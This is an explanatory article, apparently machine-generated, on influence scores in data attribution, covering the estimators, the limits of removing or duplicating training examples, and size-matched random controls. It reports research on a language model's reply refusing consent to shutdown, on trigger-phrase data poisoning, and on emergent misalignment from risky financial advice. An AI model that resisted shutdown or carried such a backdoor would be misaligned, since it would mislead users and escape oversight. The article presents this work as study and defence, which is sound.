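# Removing or duplicating training examples by influence score, and the role of size-matched random controls

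## Influence scores and how they are used

An influence score estimates how much a training example contributed to something the trained model does. The example may be a labelled photograph, a sentence or a longer stretch of text. The behaviour may be as narrow as an error on one test image or as broad as a language model's grammatical ability. Influence scores are part of data attribution, the field that traces models' behaviour back to their training data. Because the scores are only estimates, researchers test them by removing or duplicating the high-scoring examples, retraining the model and measuring how its behaviour changes. They also need to know how much the behaviour would change if they removed or duplicated the same number of randomly chosen examples.

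A model such as a neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the model predicts each example. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ over the training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$.

The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters a small step against the gradient lowers the loss on that example, and training consists of many such steps. Retraining means running the training procedure again on altered data.

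An influence score explains a quantity called the target measure, written $f(\theta)$. This is often the loss on one test example or a whole test set, but it can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the probability of a certain answer or the strength of an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text). The rate of a behaviour, counted over sampled outputs, does not vary smoothly, so it needs a stand-in such as the probability of typical responses.

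### The question and the formula

Every influence score estimates, in some form, how the model would behave if a training example were absent or counted for more. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and retrain, but doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 takes 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, introduced to deep learning a faster method from robust statistics, the study of how much an estimate depends on individual data points. They gave one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective and calculated how fast the best parameters change as $\epsilon$ increases from zero.

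The derivation is short. At the minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight upsets this balance by $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$, and the parameters have to shift until the rest of the data pushes back equally hard. For a small shift $\Delta$ that push is $H\Delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Hence $H\Delta=-\epsilon\nabla L(z)$, or $\Delta=-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Multiplying by the gradient of the target measure turns the shift in parameters into a change in $f$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the score:

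$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, the example's own gradient, sets the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, so its score is near zero, while an outlier with high loss can have a strong pull. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

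The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples. It shrinks the shift in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters that way would quickly raise the loss on those examples. In flat directions the loss barely changes, so the shift is large. Koh and Liang showed the effect of leaving out the Hessian with a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of the same digit as the test image appeared to help, whereas the full formula correctly marked many of them as harmful. The last factor, the gradient of the target measure, picks out the part of the shift that changes $f$. An example can move the parameters a long way and still score zero if that movement doesn't affect $f$.

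Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$ and adding a second copy to $\epsilon=+1/n$. The predicted changes in $f$ are $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$ and $+\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$. For example, fitting a single number to 100 measurements by least squares gives their mean. A measurement 10 above the mean has a score of $+10$ on the fitted number, so the predicted changes are a decrease of 0.1 if it is removed and an increase of 0.1 if it is duplicated. The exact figures are $10/99$, about 0.101, and $10/101$, about 0.099.

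The literature is not consistent about the sign of influence scores. In Koh and Liang's convention, a positive score means that more weight on the example raises the target measure. If the target measure is the strength of a skill, the examples that build the skill have positive scores. If it is a loss, the helpful examples have negative scores, and *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the most helpful examples as those with the most negative scores. "High-scoring" examples are those with scores furthest in the direction of interest, whether that is positive or negative.

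Koh and Liang tested the approximation by comparing predicted and actual changes after leaving out single examples. The two matched closely for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, the correlation over the 100 most influential examples was still 0.86. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and parameters at its lowest point, neither of which holds for large networks.

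In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that influence scores for neural networks match the results of actual retraining poorly. They interpret the scores as approximating a more local effect, which is how the trained model's parameters would change if an example gained weight while a penalty kept the model close to its current parameters and outputs. They therefore expected the scores to miss some effects of a full training run, including the formation of complex circuits. Adding up scores to predict the effect of a large set of examples introduces further error.

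### The main estimators

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion rows and a billion columns, which makes it too large to compute in practice. *Concept Influence* (2026) places the available methods on a spectrum from gradient-based estimates to retraining on subsets of the data.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the same formula but replaces the Hessian with an approximation that takes less compute. It treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then refits the amount of curvature along each direction. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters, though their scores covered only the parameters in one type of layer. Multiplying the target gradient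 by the inverse of the approximated Hessian takes a lot of compute, but this step is needed only once per target measure. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists).

TracIn does not use the Hessian. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) credited each example with the fall in test loss at the steps of an actual training run that used it. In practice, they computed the dot product of the training and test gradients at saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and summed the products, weighted by the size of the training step. A positive dot product means that a step on the training example lowers the test loss, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives from a single update. Positive TracIn scores therefore mark helpful examples,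 the reverse of Koh and Liang's sign convention for a loss.

TracIn also measures something slightly different, since it divides the progress made in the actual training run among the training examples. Garima and colleagues saw this as an advantage when a dataset contains copies, because deleting one copy probably changes nothing, even though the copies together matter a good deal.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the result. It then averages over several models trained on random subsets, because two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently, and no training example can account for that difference. Its version of the influence formula has no minus sign.

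One way to compute influence scores is to retrain a model many times on different subsets of the data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which training images were present, and they used the regression weights as scores. This method needs no theory of how training works, and its predictions are accurate. For half of the test images, they could make models misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images. However, training so many models takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues reported that TRAK predicted about as well with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation, but they too used models far smaller than today's language models.

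*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared influence estimators on selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts to their sources. No estimator was best on all three tasks.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, examined why the methods fail. They trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. When a single document stated a fact, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated it, fewer than 10% of those documents appeared in TRAK's top 50. Between the same two cases, EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

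Part of the problem is the gradient. The usual loss scales each word's gradient by one minus the probability the model gives that word, so a fact the model has learned thoroughly barely affects the score. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and repeated a removal test on a separate set of real facts. Retraining without TRAK's top-ranked documents had reduced the model's accuracy by 8% before the change, and it reduced accuracy by 40% afterward. The result of a removal test can therefore be weak or strong depending on a detail of the scoring, even when the model and data are the same.

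### Two purposes and one experiment

One reason people compute influence scores is to train a better model, by pruning examples that seem to hurt it or giving more weight to those that seem to help. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset, scored each email by its influence on its own loss, and simulated checking and correcting labels in order of score. This repaired the dataset faster than checking emails at random or in order of loss. Language model developers usually use influence scores to choose training data. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes TracIn and a related method, LESS, as scoring candidates by how closely their gradients resemble those of validation examples that represent the target task. The measure of success is the final model's performance, so if a filter that takes less compute produces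 an equally good model, it doesn't matter whether the scores were right about any given example.

The other purpose is to explain a skill or behaviour by showing which examples gave rise to it. Koh and Liang built a small test case with a known answer. They took data on diabetic patients and removed most of the children, so that three of the four remaining had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on this data to predict readmission misjudged many children in the test set. They then scored the roughly 20,000 training patients by their influence on one of these errors. Each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list.

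In large models, nobody knows beforehand which training texts influenced a given output. Grosse and colleagues looked for the texts that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a science fiction passage about a ship's computer named Hal, while for an 810-million-parameter model, the top results merely shared words such as "continue" with the reply. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies the same kind of score to grammatical generalisation. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replace the loss with a test of a single attention head to find the text that produced induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B after the next A.

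How relevant the top examples look is not a reliable sign of whether the influence scores are right, because an example's influence can differ from its resemblance to the case being explained. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data and found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question.

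Both purposes lead to the same experiment. The researcher scores the training examples against a target measure, removes or duplicates the top $k$, retrains, and compares the new model with others. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports a simple version with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The experimenters ranked blocks of Wikipedia text by their summed scores on 50 validation blocks and removed the top 50, then the top 100, and so on up to 300. Each time, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 for three passes on the remaining blocks and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They did the same after removing the same numbers of blocks in random order.

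Chen and colleagues used influence scores to try to explain how induction heads form in models of 14 to 160 million parameters. During the part of training when these heads appear, they selected at most a tenth of the training samples by score and, in separate runs, either set those samples' gradients to zero or inserted extra copies. They tracked the strength of the heads and compared it with control runs that treated the same number of random samples in the same way.

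## What changes in training when examples are removed or duplicated

An influence score describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but removal sets that weight to zero and duplication doubles it, usually for hundreds or thousands of examples at once. Using the scores to predict the result assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change, which is usually not true.

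### The mean of n numbers

The mean is simple enough to show this curve exactly. Suppose that $n$ numbers have mean $m$, and that the $k$ numbers in the selected set have mean $s$. All the numbers add up to $nm$ and the selected ones to $ks$. Removal leaves $n-k$ numbers with a total of $nm-ks$. Duplication gives $n+k$ numbers with a total of $nm+ks$. Dividing each total by its count and subtracting the old mean gives the shifts:

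$$\text{removal: } -\frac{k(s-m)}{n-k} \qquad\qquad \text{duplication: } +\frac{k(s-m)}{n+k}$$

The sum of the $k$ influence scores predicts a shift of $k(s-m)/n$, in opposite directions for removal and duplication. The true shift is $n/(n-k)$ times the prediction for removal and $n/(n+k)$ times for duplication.

| Share of the data selected | Removal: true shift ÷ prediction | Duplication: true shift ÷ prediction |
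|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The score assumes that the mean is always taken over $n$ numbers. Removal leaves only $n-k$, so each has more effect on the mean, which moves further than predicted. Duplication raises the count to $n+k$, so the mean moves less than predicted, and each further copy adds less than the one before. If the selected set is a tenth of the data, nine extra copies of it move the mean by $0.47(s-m)$, about half of the predicted $0.9(s-m)$. No number of copies can move the mean past $s$.

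Removing half of the numbers moves the mean three times as far as duplicating the same half, whichever half is chosen. The correction depends only on $k$ and $n$, so it doesn't change the ranking of sets of the same size. In most models, the correction also depends on which examples are chosen, because some constrain the fit more than others.

### Why summed scores can miss a group's effect

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) derived a two-part correction for groups. The first part multiplies the summed scores by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the data removed. This factor equals $n/(n-k)$, which makes the estimate exact for the mean. The second part captures interactions between examples that a plain sum leaves out, by comparing the average curvature of the group's loss with that of the whole dataset. It is zero for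 the mean because every number contributes the same curvature. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, with half of the training examples removed, the full correction raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects by more than 55%. For deep networks, neither the plain sum nor the corrected version gave good estimates.

At least for simple models, adding up individual influence scores is a good way to rank groups of training examples by the effect of removing them. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with logistic regressions on five datasets, using 1,700 groups per dataset that each contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, some shared a feature or formed a cluster, and some consisted of the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on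 a test example. The summed scores ranked the groups in nearly the same order as retraining without them did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (1 means an identical order).

The predicted sizes of the effects were often far off. The sums generally underestimated the effect of removing a group, except for some groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Koh and colleagues noted that the sums tend to overestimate the effect of adding a group, as with the mean.

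They also showed that the good ranking is not guaranteed. They compared the summed scores with the Newton step, a more accurate estimate that recomputes the Hessian without the removed examples and then takes a single step from the trained parameters. On artificial data, the two estimates disagreed for some groups even about the direction of the effect.

The ranking can also fail when a group consists only of identical copies of one example. Let $h$ be the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that one copy supplies. Removing $k$ copies changes a prediction by $1/(1-kh)$ times the sum of their scores, a formula that is exact for least squares. If $h$ is 0.3, removing one copy has 1.4 times the predicted effect, while removing three has ten times, because the remaining data does little to constrain the fit in that direction. By the same algebra, adding three more copies has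 only 0.53 times the predicted effect. Removing a group with modest scores can therefore change predictions a lot if the remaining data contains little information about the same cases.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed dividing each example's score by $1-h$, so that scores can still be added to estimate a group's effect. They tested this on logistic regressions for images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The ordinary scores typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled ones were close to the true values. The improvement was largest when the model had about as many parameters as examples, or more, since a single example can then supply much of the curvature in its own direction. But rescaling corrects for each example separately. For the mean, $h$ is $1/n$, so the rescaled scores of a group add up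 to $k(s-m)/(n-1)$, where the correct denominator is $n-k$. When a tenth of the data is removed, this estimate is hardly more accurate than the one from ordinary scores.

How fast the error grows with the number of removed examples, $k$, depends on which examples are removed. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyzes logistic regression on normally distributed features, with a dataset much larger than the square of both $k$ and the number of parameters. When $k$ is well above the number of parameters, the typical error in the parameters grows as $k^{1.5}$ for a random group, up to logarithmic factors. For the worst possible group, the paper's upper limit on the error grows as $k^2$. Doubling $k$ therefore multiplies the typical error by about 2.8 and the upper limit by 4. High-scoring examples tend to shift the parameters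 in the same direction, so they resemble the worst case more than a random group does. The scores may thus be less accurate for the group they are used to select than for a random group of the same size.

The $k$ highest-scoring examples also may not be the set of size $k$ with the largest effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes cancellation, where removing two influential examples together changes the model less than removing just one of them. For such cases, the paper proposes an adaptive method that removes the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again, and repeats. In linear regression, this method provably finds the most influential pair in certain cases of cancellation where ranking by individual effect fails.

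Even the adaptive method can miss the best set, meaning the one whose removal has the largest effect. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) points out that each set the method builds contains the previous one, but the best set of ten may leave out the example with the largest effect on its own. A single ranking would also miss an example whose effect appears only after others are removed. So if removing the top $k$ examples changes little, removing a different set of $k$ examples might still change a lot.

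### Neural networks

In neural networks the curve is only part of the problem. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

1. The scores describe a small move away from the trained parameters, while retraining usually starts again from the initial weights and may end up somewhere else.
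2. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a small constant to it, called damping, which has the same effect as penalising any move away from the trained parameters.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after further training comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the removed example.
4. The scores extend a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

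The first three parts accounted for most of the gap in every network Bae and colleagues studied. To measure the gap, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retrained. For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was −0.55 when they retrained from the initial weights and 0.22 when they continued from the trained ones. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02. When they instead compared the scores with the more local effect that Grosse and colleagues later adopted, which keeps the model close to its trained state, the correlations rose to 0.98 for the small network and 0.81 for ResNet-20. Each figure is rough because it comes from only 20 deletions, but the difference is large.

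Each of these deletions removed only one example. When Bae and colleagues removed more, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply and the choice of starting point mattered more. Removing a large selected set from a neural network is therefore a hard test for influence scores.

The length of training after the change also matters. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) studies two training runs with the same starting weights and batches but slightly different losses. The difference in the loss changes one step, which changes the gradient at the next step, and so on. The paper's upper limit on the distance between the runs grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. TracIn ignores this effect on later steps and simply adds up the contributions of separate steps. In experiments with the language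 model BERT and a ResNet, influence scores predicted the change in parameters for only a limited number of steps.

For this reason, Schioppa and colleagues recommended using the scores to correct a model's mistakes instead. They found that a few extra training steps on the influential examples could do this.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, also tested the scores against the results of further training the finished model. Gradient-only estimates could be accurate at first but got worse as training went on. The accuracy of Hessian-based estimates lasted longer but never matched the initial accuracy of the gradient-only estimates.

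A failed retraining experiment therefore has two possible explanations. Either the scores were inaccurate for the trained model, or they were accurate but the effect did not carry over to a new training run. A successful experiment is more informative, because the effect appears only if it persists across all five gaps.

### Which counterfactual?

These studies attribute the gap partly to a difference in the questions being asked. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point by defining influence as the expected difference in a behaviour between the original model and a counterfactual one. This difference has a definite value only after the researcher has chosen the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the example, and the training that follows. Two methods that differ in any of these choices can rank examples differently even when both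 are exactly right.

One experiment compared two rankings of 1,000 training examples, one by the effect of removing each example and the other by the effect of giving it extra weight. The model was a logistic regression trained on 20,000 small pictures of clothing, which is simple enough that the true effect of each change could be computed. For the smallest weight, 0.00001, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.980 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). For a weight of 0.1 it was 0.771. The overlap between the two lists of the top 5% fell from 94% to 59%, which matters more in practice because these are the examples an experimenter would select. If the training loss is an average, as is usual, one extra copy of an example corresponds to a weight of 0.00005. The smallest weight is then a fifth of a copy and the largest is 2,000 copies, so duplicating examples once should rank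 them much as removal does in a model of this kind.

In a small convolutional network, the agreement disappeared. The correlations between the effects of removing an example and giving it extra weight were −0.05 and 0.06. The two methods agreed on whether an example helped or hurt in only 5% and 11% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The unfinished training that Bae and colleagues described may be the reason. If further training lowers the loss no matter which example is changed, an example will look harmful when it is removed and helpful when it is given extra weight. Comparing the result with those for other examples treated the same way would reveal this general drop in loss.

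The choice of subsequent training had an even larger effect on the ranking of examples in the logistic regression. The ranking after a single gradient step had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking that the inverse Hessian gives for full re-optimisation. The ranking also depended on which behaviour was measured. Rankings by effect on the loss and by effect on the logit, the model's raw output for the correct class, had a correlation of 0.41.

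The choice of attribution method and target measure can determine whether a removal experiment works. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which were poisoned with a wrong answer and a trigger phrase in a certain context. The model then gave the wrong answer to 81% of new questions that combined the phrase and the context. They used TracIn to select 500 training examples. When the target measure was the logit of the answer, 84% of the selected examples were poisoned, compared with 50% when it was the loss averaged over the whole response. Retraining without the examples selected by the logit cut the rate of wrong answers from 81% to 5%, as low as removing all the poisoned examples did. TRAK and LESS found few of the poisoned examples, and removing their selections barely changed the rate.

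They got a similar result with an image classifier after giving a fifth of its 45,000 training images wrong labels. Removing the tenth of images with the highest TracIn scores raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit as the target measure and by 1.1 points with the loss, while removing a random tenth lowered it. No target measure was best throughout, as another estimator did better with the loss than with the logit.

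### Different ways to remove examples

"Removal" can refer to several different changes to a training run. The simplest is to delete the selected examples and make the same number of passes over the rest, as in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. Deleting a tenth of the data then also removes a tenth of the training steps. A model that has not finished learning will do worse at many things with fewer steps, whichever examples are missing. Most training runs also follow a schedule that raises the learning rate (the size of each step) at the start and lowers it towards the end. If the schedule depends on the length of the run, shortening the run changes the learning rate for the remaining examples.

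The experimenter can instead keep the number of steps fixed and replace the removed examples in each batch, the group of examples processed in one step. If the replacements come from the remaining data, removing a tenth of the examples means that each remaining example is used 1.11 times as often. Large language models often see most of their text only once, so the replacements may be new text, in which case the experiment measures the combined effect of removing the original text and adding the replacements.

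Masking the gradients disturbs the training schedule least. The selected examples stay in their batches, but the experimenter sets their gradients to zero so that the model learns nothing from them. Chen and colleagues removed examples this way and kept the original data order, random seeds and training settings of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For the smallest model, they scored the 1,024,000 samples from 1,000 training steps and selected 100,000 of them.

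Masking still leaves a choice about how to average the gradients. If a tenth of a batch is masked, dividing the sum of the remaining gradients by the full batch size makes the step smaller, much as a lower learning rate would. Dividing by the number of unmasked examples instead keeps the step at about its usual size and gives each of those examples more weight. Many optimisers, including Adam, rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which may partly remove the difference.

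Replacement keeps both the amount of data and the number of steps the same. If $k$ numbers with mean $r$ replace the selected ones in the example above, the mean shifts by $k(r-s)/n$. The denominator is still $n$, so the response is linear. With random replacements, $r$ equals $m$ on average, so the average shift equals the one the scores predict for removal. But any single result depends on the replacements as much as on the selected set. Chen and colleagues compared high-scoring samples from different periods of training by replacing those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with samples from earlier or later steps.

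The stage of training the examples come from also matters. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Rosser and Lee described filtering documents out of a fine-tuning dataset and retraining. Each time, they started from a partly trained seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model and trained only a small set of added weights. This kind of removal tests what the documents contribute during fine-tuning, because the model keeps anything it had already learned from similar text.

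### Different ways to duplicate examples

Duplication raises the same questions, and also raises the question of when the model should see the copies. Chen and colleagues tried inserting them all together and spreading them through part of the run. For natural text in the smallest Pythia model, spreading them out worked better at every quantity they tried. They suggest that a block of similar examples disrupts training, whereas scattered copies keep the data mixture close to the original. For artificial text, which method worked better depended on the quantity, and they did not determine why.

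In their main experiment with the same model, they inserted 100,000 copies at step 900. The originals came from steps 1,000 to 1,999, so the model saw the copies first. The intervention therefore changed both the timing and the amount of the text.

When a skill appears suddenly, an example's effect can depend heavily on when the model sees it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks a small Pythia model with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The influence between repeated pieces of text rose abruptly just after induction heads began to form, peaked and then levelled off. A score computed at one checkpoint may therefore poorly predict the effect of a copy seen much earlier or later.

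Extra copies usually take extra steps. At 1,024 samples per step, 100,000 copies fill about 98 steps. If the run still ends at the same step number, the last of the other data go unused. If it continues until all the data are used, the model trains for more steps. Either way, the examples after the insertion come at later steps, where the learning rate may differ. The experimenter can freeze the learning-rate schedule during the insertion, but then has to choose a learning rate for the copies.

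Upweighting avoids the extra steps by multiplying the loss of each selected example, usually within the batch where it already appears. Doubling the loss is similar to adding one copy, but a second copy produces a new gradient after the model has trained on other data, while upweighting takes one larger step from the same gradient. Many training runs also cap the size of the gradient, which can cancel some of the added weight.

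When a study removes examples by masking them and duplicates examples by inserting copies, the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare. In the experiments on the smallest Pythia model, the masked run kept the original steps, while the duplicated run received about 98 steps' worth of additional text before the scored period began.

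## What a size-matched random control measures

Removing or duplicating training examples can change a model no matter which examples the experimenter chooses. A size-matched random control removes or duplicates the same number of randomly chosen examples, which shows how much of the result would have occurred without selecting examples by influence score.

### The control and the decomposition

The control has to match the main experiment in four respects. The random examples come from the same pool of candidates as the selected examples, and there are equally many of them. They undergo the same intervention, so if the experimenter masked the gradients of the selected examples, the experimenter also masks those of the random examples. Both runs use the same training recipe, including the starting model and the learning-rate schedule.

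Let $f_0$ be the target measure in the unmodified model and $f(S)$ its value after the intervention on the selected set $S$. Let $\bar f_k$ be its average value after the same intervention on random sets of $k$ examples. Then

$$\underbrace{f(S)-f_0}_{\text{total change}} \;=\; \underbrace{\bar f_k-f_0}_{\text{size-only effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(S)-\bar f_k}_{\text{selection advantage}}$$

The equation holds for any numbers because $\bar f_k$ cancels out. It compares two ways of choosing examples and does not assume that the two parts have separate causes inside the model. The term "selection advantage" comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues' *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). They retrained from the same base model with the same settings and training data order.

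Their results also show why the control has to change random examples in the same way as the selected ones. In one experiment, they replaced the responses of 2.5% of the training examples with refusals to answer, then measured how often the model declined unanswerable questions. For Gemma3-4B, the rate rose from 42.0% to 49.3% when they rewrote examples from one end of the influence ranking, and to 47.5% when they rewrote random examples. Most of the gain came from the refusals themselves, and a control that only deleted random examples would not have shown this.

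For the mean of $n$ numbers, the size-only effect is zero, because a random set has the same mean as the whole dataset on average. The influence formula also predicts zero for any model trained to the minimum of its average loss. There, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, so their scores do too, and the predicted change for a random set averages zero. Any size-only effect in such a model must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the model's nonlinear response to large changes or a different number of training steps.

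A different target measure shows how the curve alone can produce a size-only effect. Suppose the $n$ numbers are independent draws from a population with variance $\sigma^2$, and the target measure is the squared error of their mean as an estimate of the population mean. On average this error is $\sigma^2/n$. Removing $k$ random numbers raises it to $\sigma^2/(n-k)$. Duplicating $k$ random numbers also raises it, by

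$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n+k)^2},$$

because the copies add no information and give some numbers twice the weight of others. Removing a random third of the data raises the error by half, while duplicating a random third raises it by an eighth.

The size of the selection advantage depends on the pool from which the random control is drawn. A random draw from the whole pool usually includes some of the selected examples. Excluding them inflates the advantage because the control then represents only the unselected examples. For the mean, the inflation factor is $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ of $n$ examples are selected, which is 1.11 when the selected set is a tenth of the data and 2 when it is half.

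### The argument for the control

The case for the control rests on four premises:

1. Using scores to select examples presupposes a comparison, namely that these examples affect the target measure more than others in the pool do, or in a different direction.
2. Intervening on any $k$ examples can change the target measure, because it alters the amount of data and training and because even average examples contribute something.
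3. The same intervention on random sets of $k$ examples produces these general changes to the same extent, on average.
4. Apart from chance, the selected set differs from the random sets only because the scores picked it.

If all four conditions hold and the selected set has a larger effect than chance can explain, the scores must contain information about which examples matter. If its effect is no larger, the scores did no better than random selection, even if the model changed a lot.

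The third premise is the easiest to violate. If the selected documents are unusually long, removing them removes more text than removing the same number of random documents. The fourth premise does not explain why those examples were selected. Selection by influence score might simply favour long or difficult texts, in which case the advantage is real but a much simpler rule could have produced it.

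### The risky-finance test

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a convenient test of influence scores because the experimenter knows which examples caused the harmful answers.

The team behind the OLMo-3 filtering experiments described earlier used such a test to check their methods. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. They then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples and retrained.

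The rate fell by 6.57 percentage points, to 12.15%, when they chose the examples by EK-FAC score, and by 4.78 points, to 13.94%, when they chose at random. So 4.78 of the 6.57 points appear without selecting by score, and the selection advantage is the remaining 1.79 points. The table gives the results for all their selection methods, with changes shown as drops in percentage points.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Finance examples removed | Misalignment rate | Total drop | Selection advantage |
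|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% | 4.78 | – |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% | 6.57 | 1.79 |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% | 12.58 | 7.80 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% | 16.07 | 11.29 |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% | 18.72 | 13.94 |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% | 18.72 | 13.94 |

The activation method measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity, and ranks a document highly if the shift on that document resembles the shift on questions that bring out the behaviour. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the same internal activity to separate responses that show the behaviour from those that don't. The judge is a second language model that rates each document. The source-label oracle, in the last row, removes exactly the 6,000 finance examples.

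Since the rate cannot fall below zero, the largest possible selection advantage is 13.94 points. EK-FAC achieved 13% of that, the activation method 56%, the probe 81% and the judge 100%. If EK-FAC were compared only with the unmodified model, it would seem to have achieved 35% of what was possible.

The size-only effect in this test includes the effect of seeing less bad advice as well as that of a smaller dataset. Random removal took out about half of the bad advice and half of the harmless conversations, leaving their proportions nearly unchanged. The 4.78-point drop is what removing examples by uninformative scores would have produced. It does not show how much of the drop in the EK-FAC run came from the smaller dataset, because that run kept only 1,751 finance examples and the random run kept 2,981. The drop from random removal is 73% of the EK-FAC drop when both are measured in percentage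 points, but 68% when they are measured as differences in the logarithm of the rate.

The team reported one rate per condition and no repeated runs. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. EK-FAC's 1.79-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that it beat random selection. Sampling error cannot explain the much larger advantages of the probe and the judge. This was also the easy case, since the same methods did much worse on ordinary assistant behaviours.

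### Why the unmodified model is not enough

The unmodified model shows what would have happened without the intervention, and for some practical decisions that is the only comparison needed. If removing 6,000 documents makes a model safer and does no harm elsewhere, a developer can remove them without knowing whether the influence scores were responsible for the improvement. But the developer would also want to know whether removing the same number of documents at random, which requires no scoring, achieves most of the same improvement.

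Comparing only with the unmodified model can make a failure look like a success. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-7B on 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 estimated to contribute most to its refusal of harmful requests. Deleting these examples should weaken refusal, and compared with the unmodified model, it did on four of five benchmarks of harmful requests. On HarmBench, for example, the safety score fell from 0.841 to 0.825.

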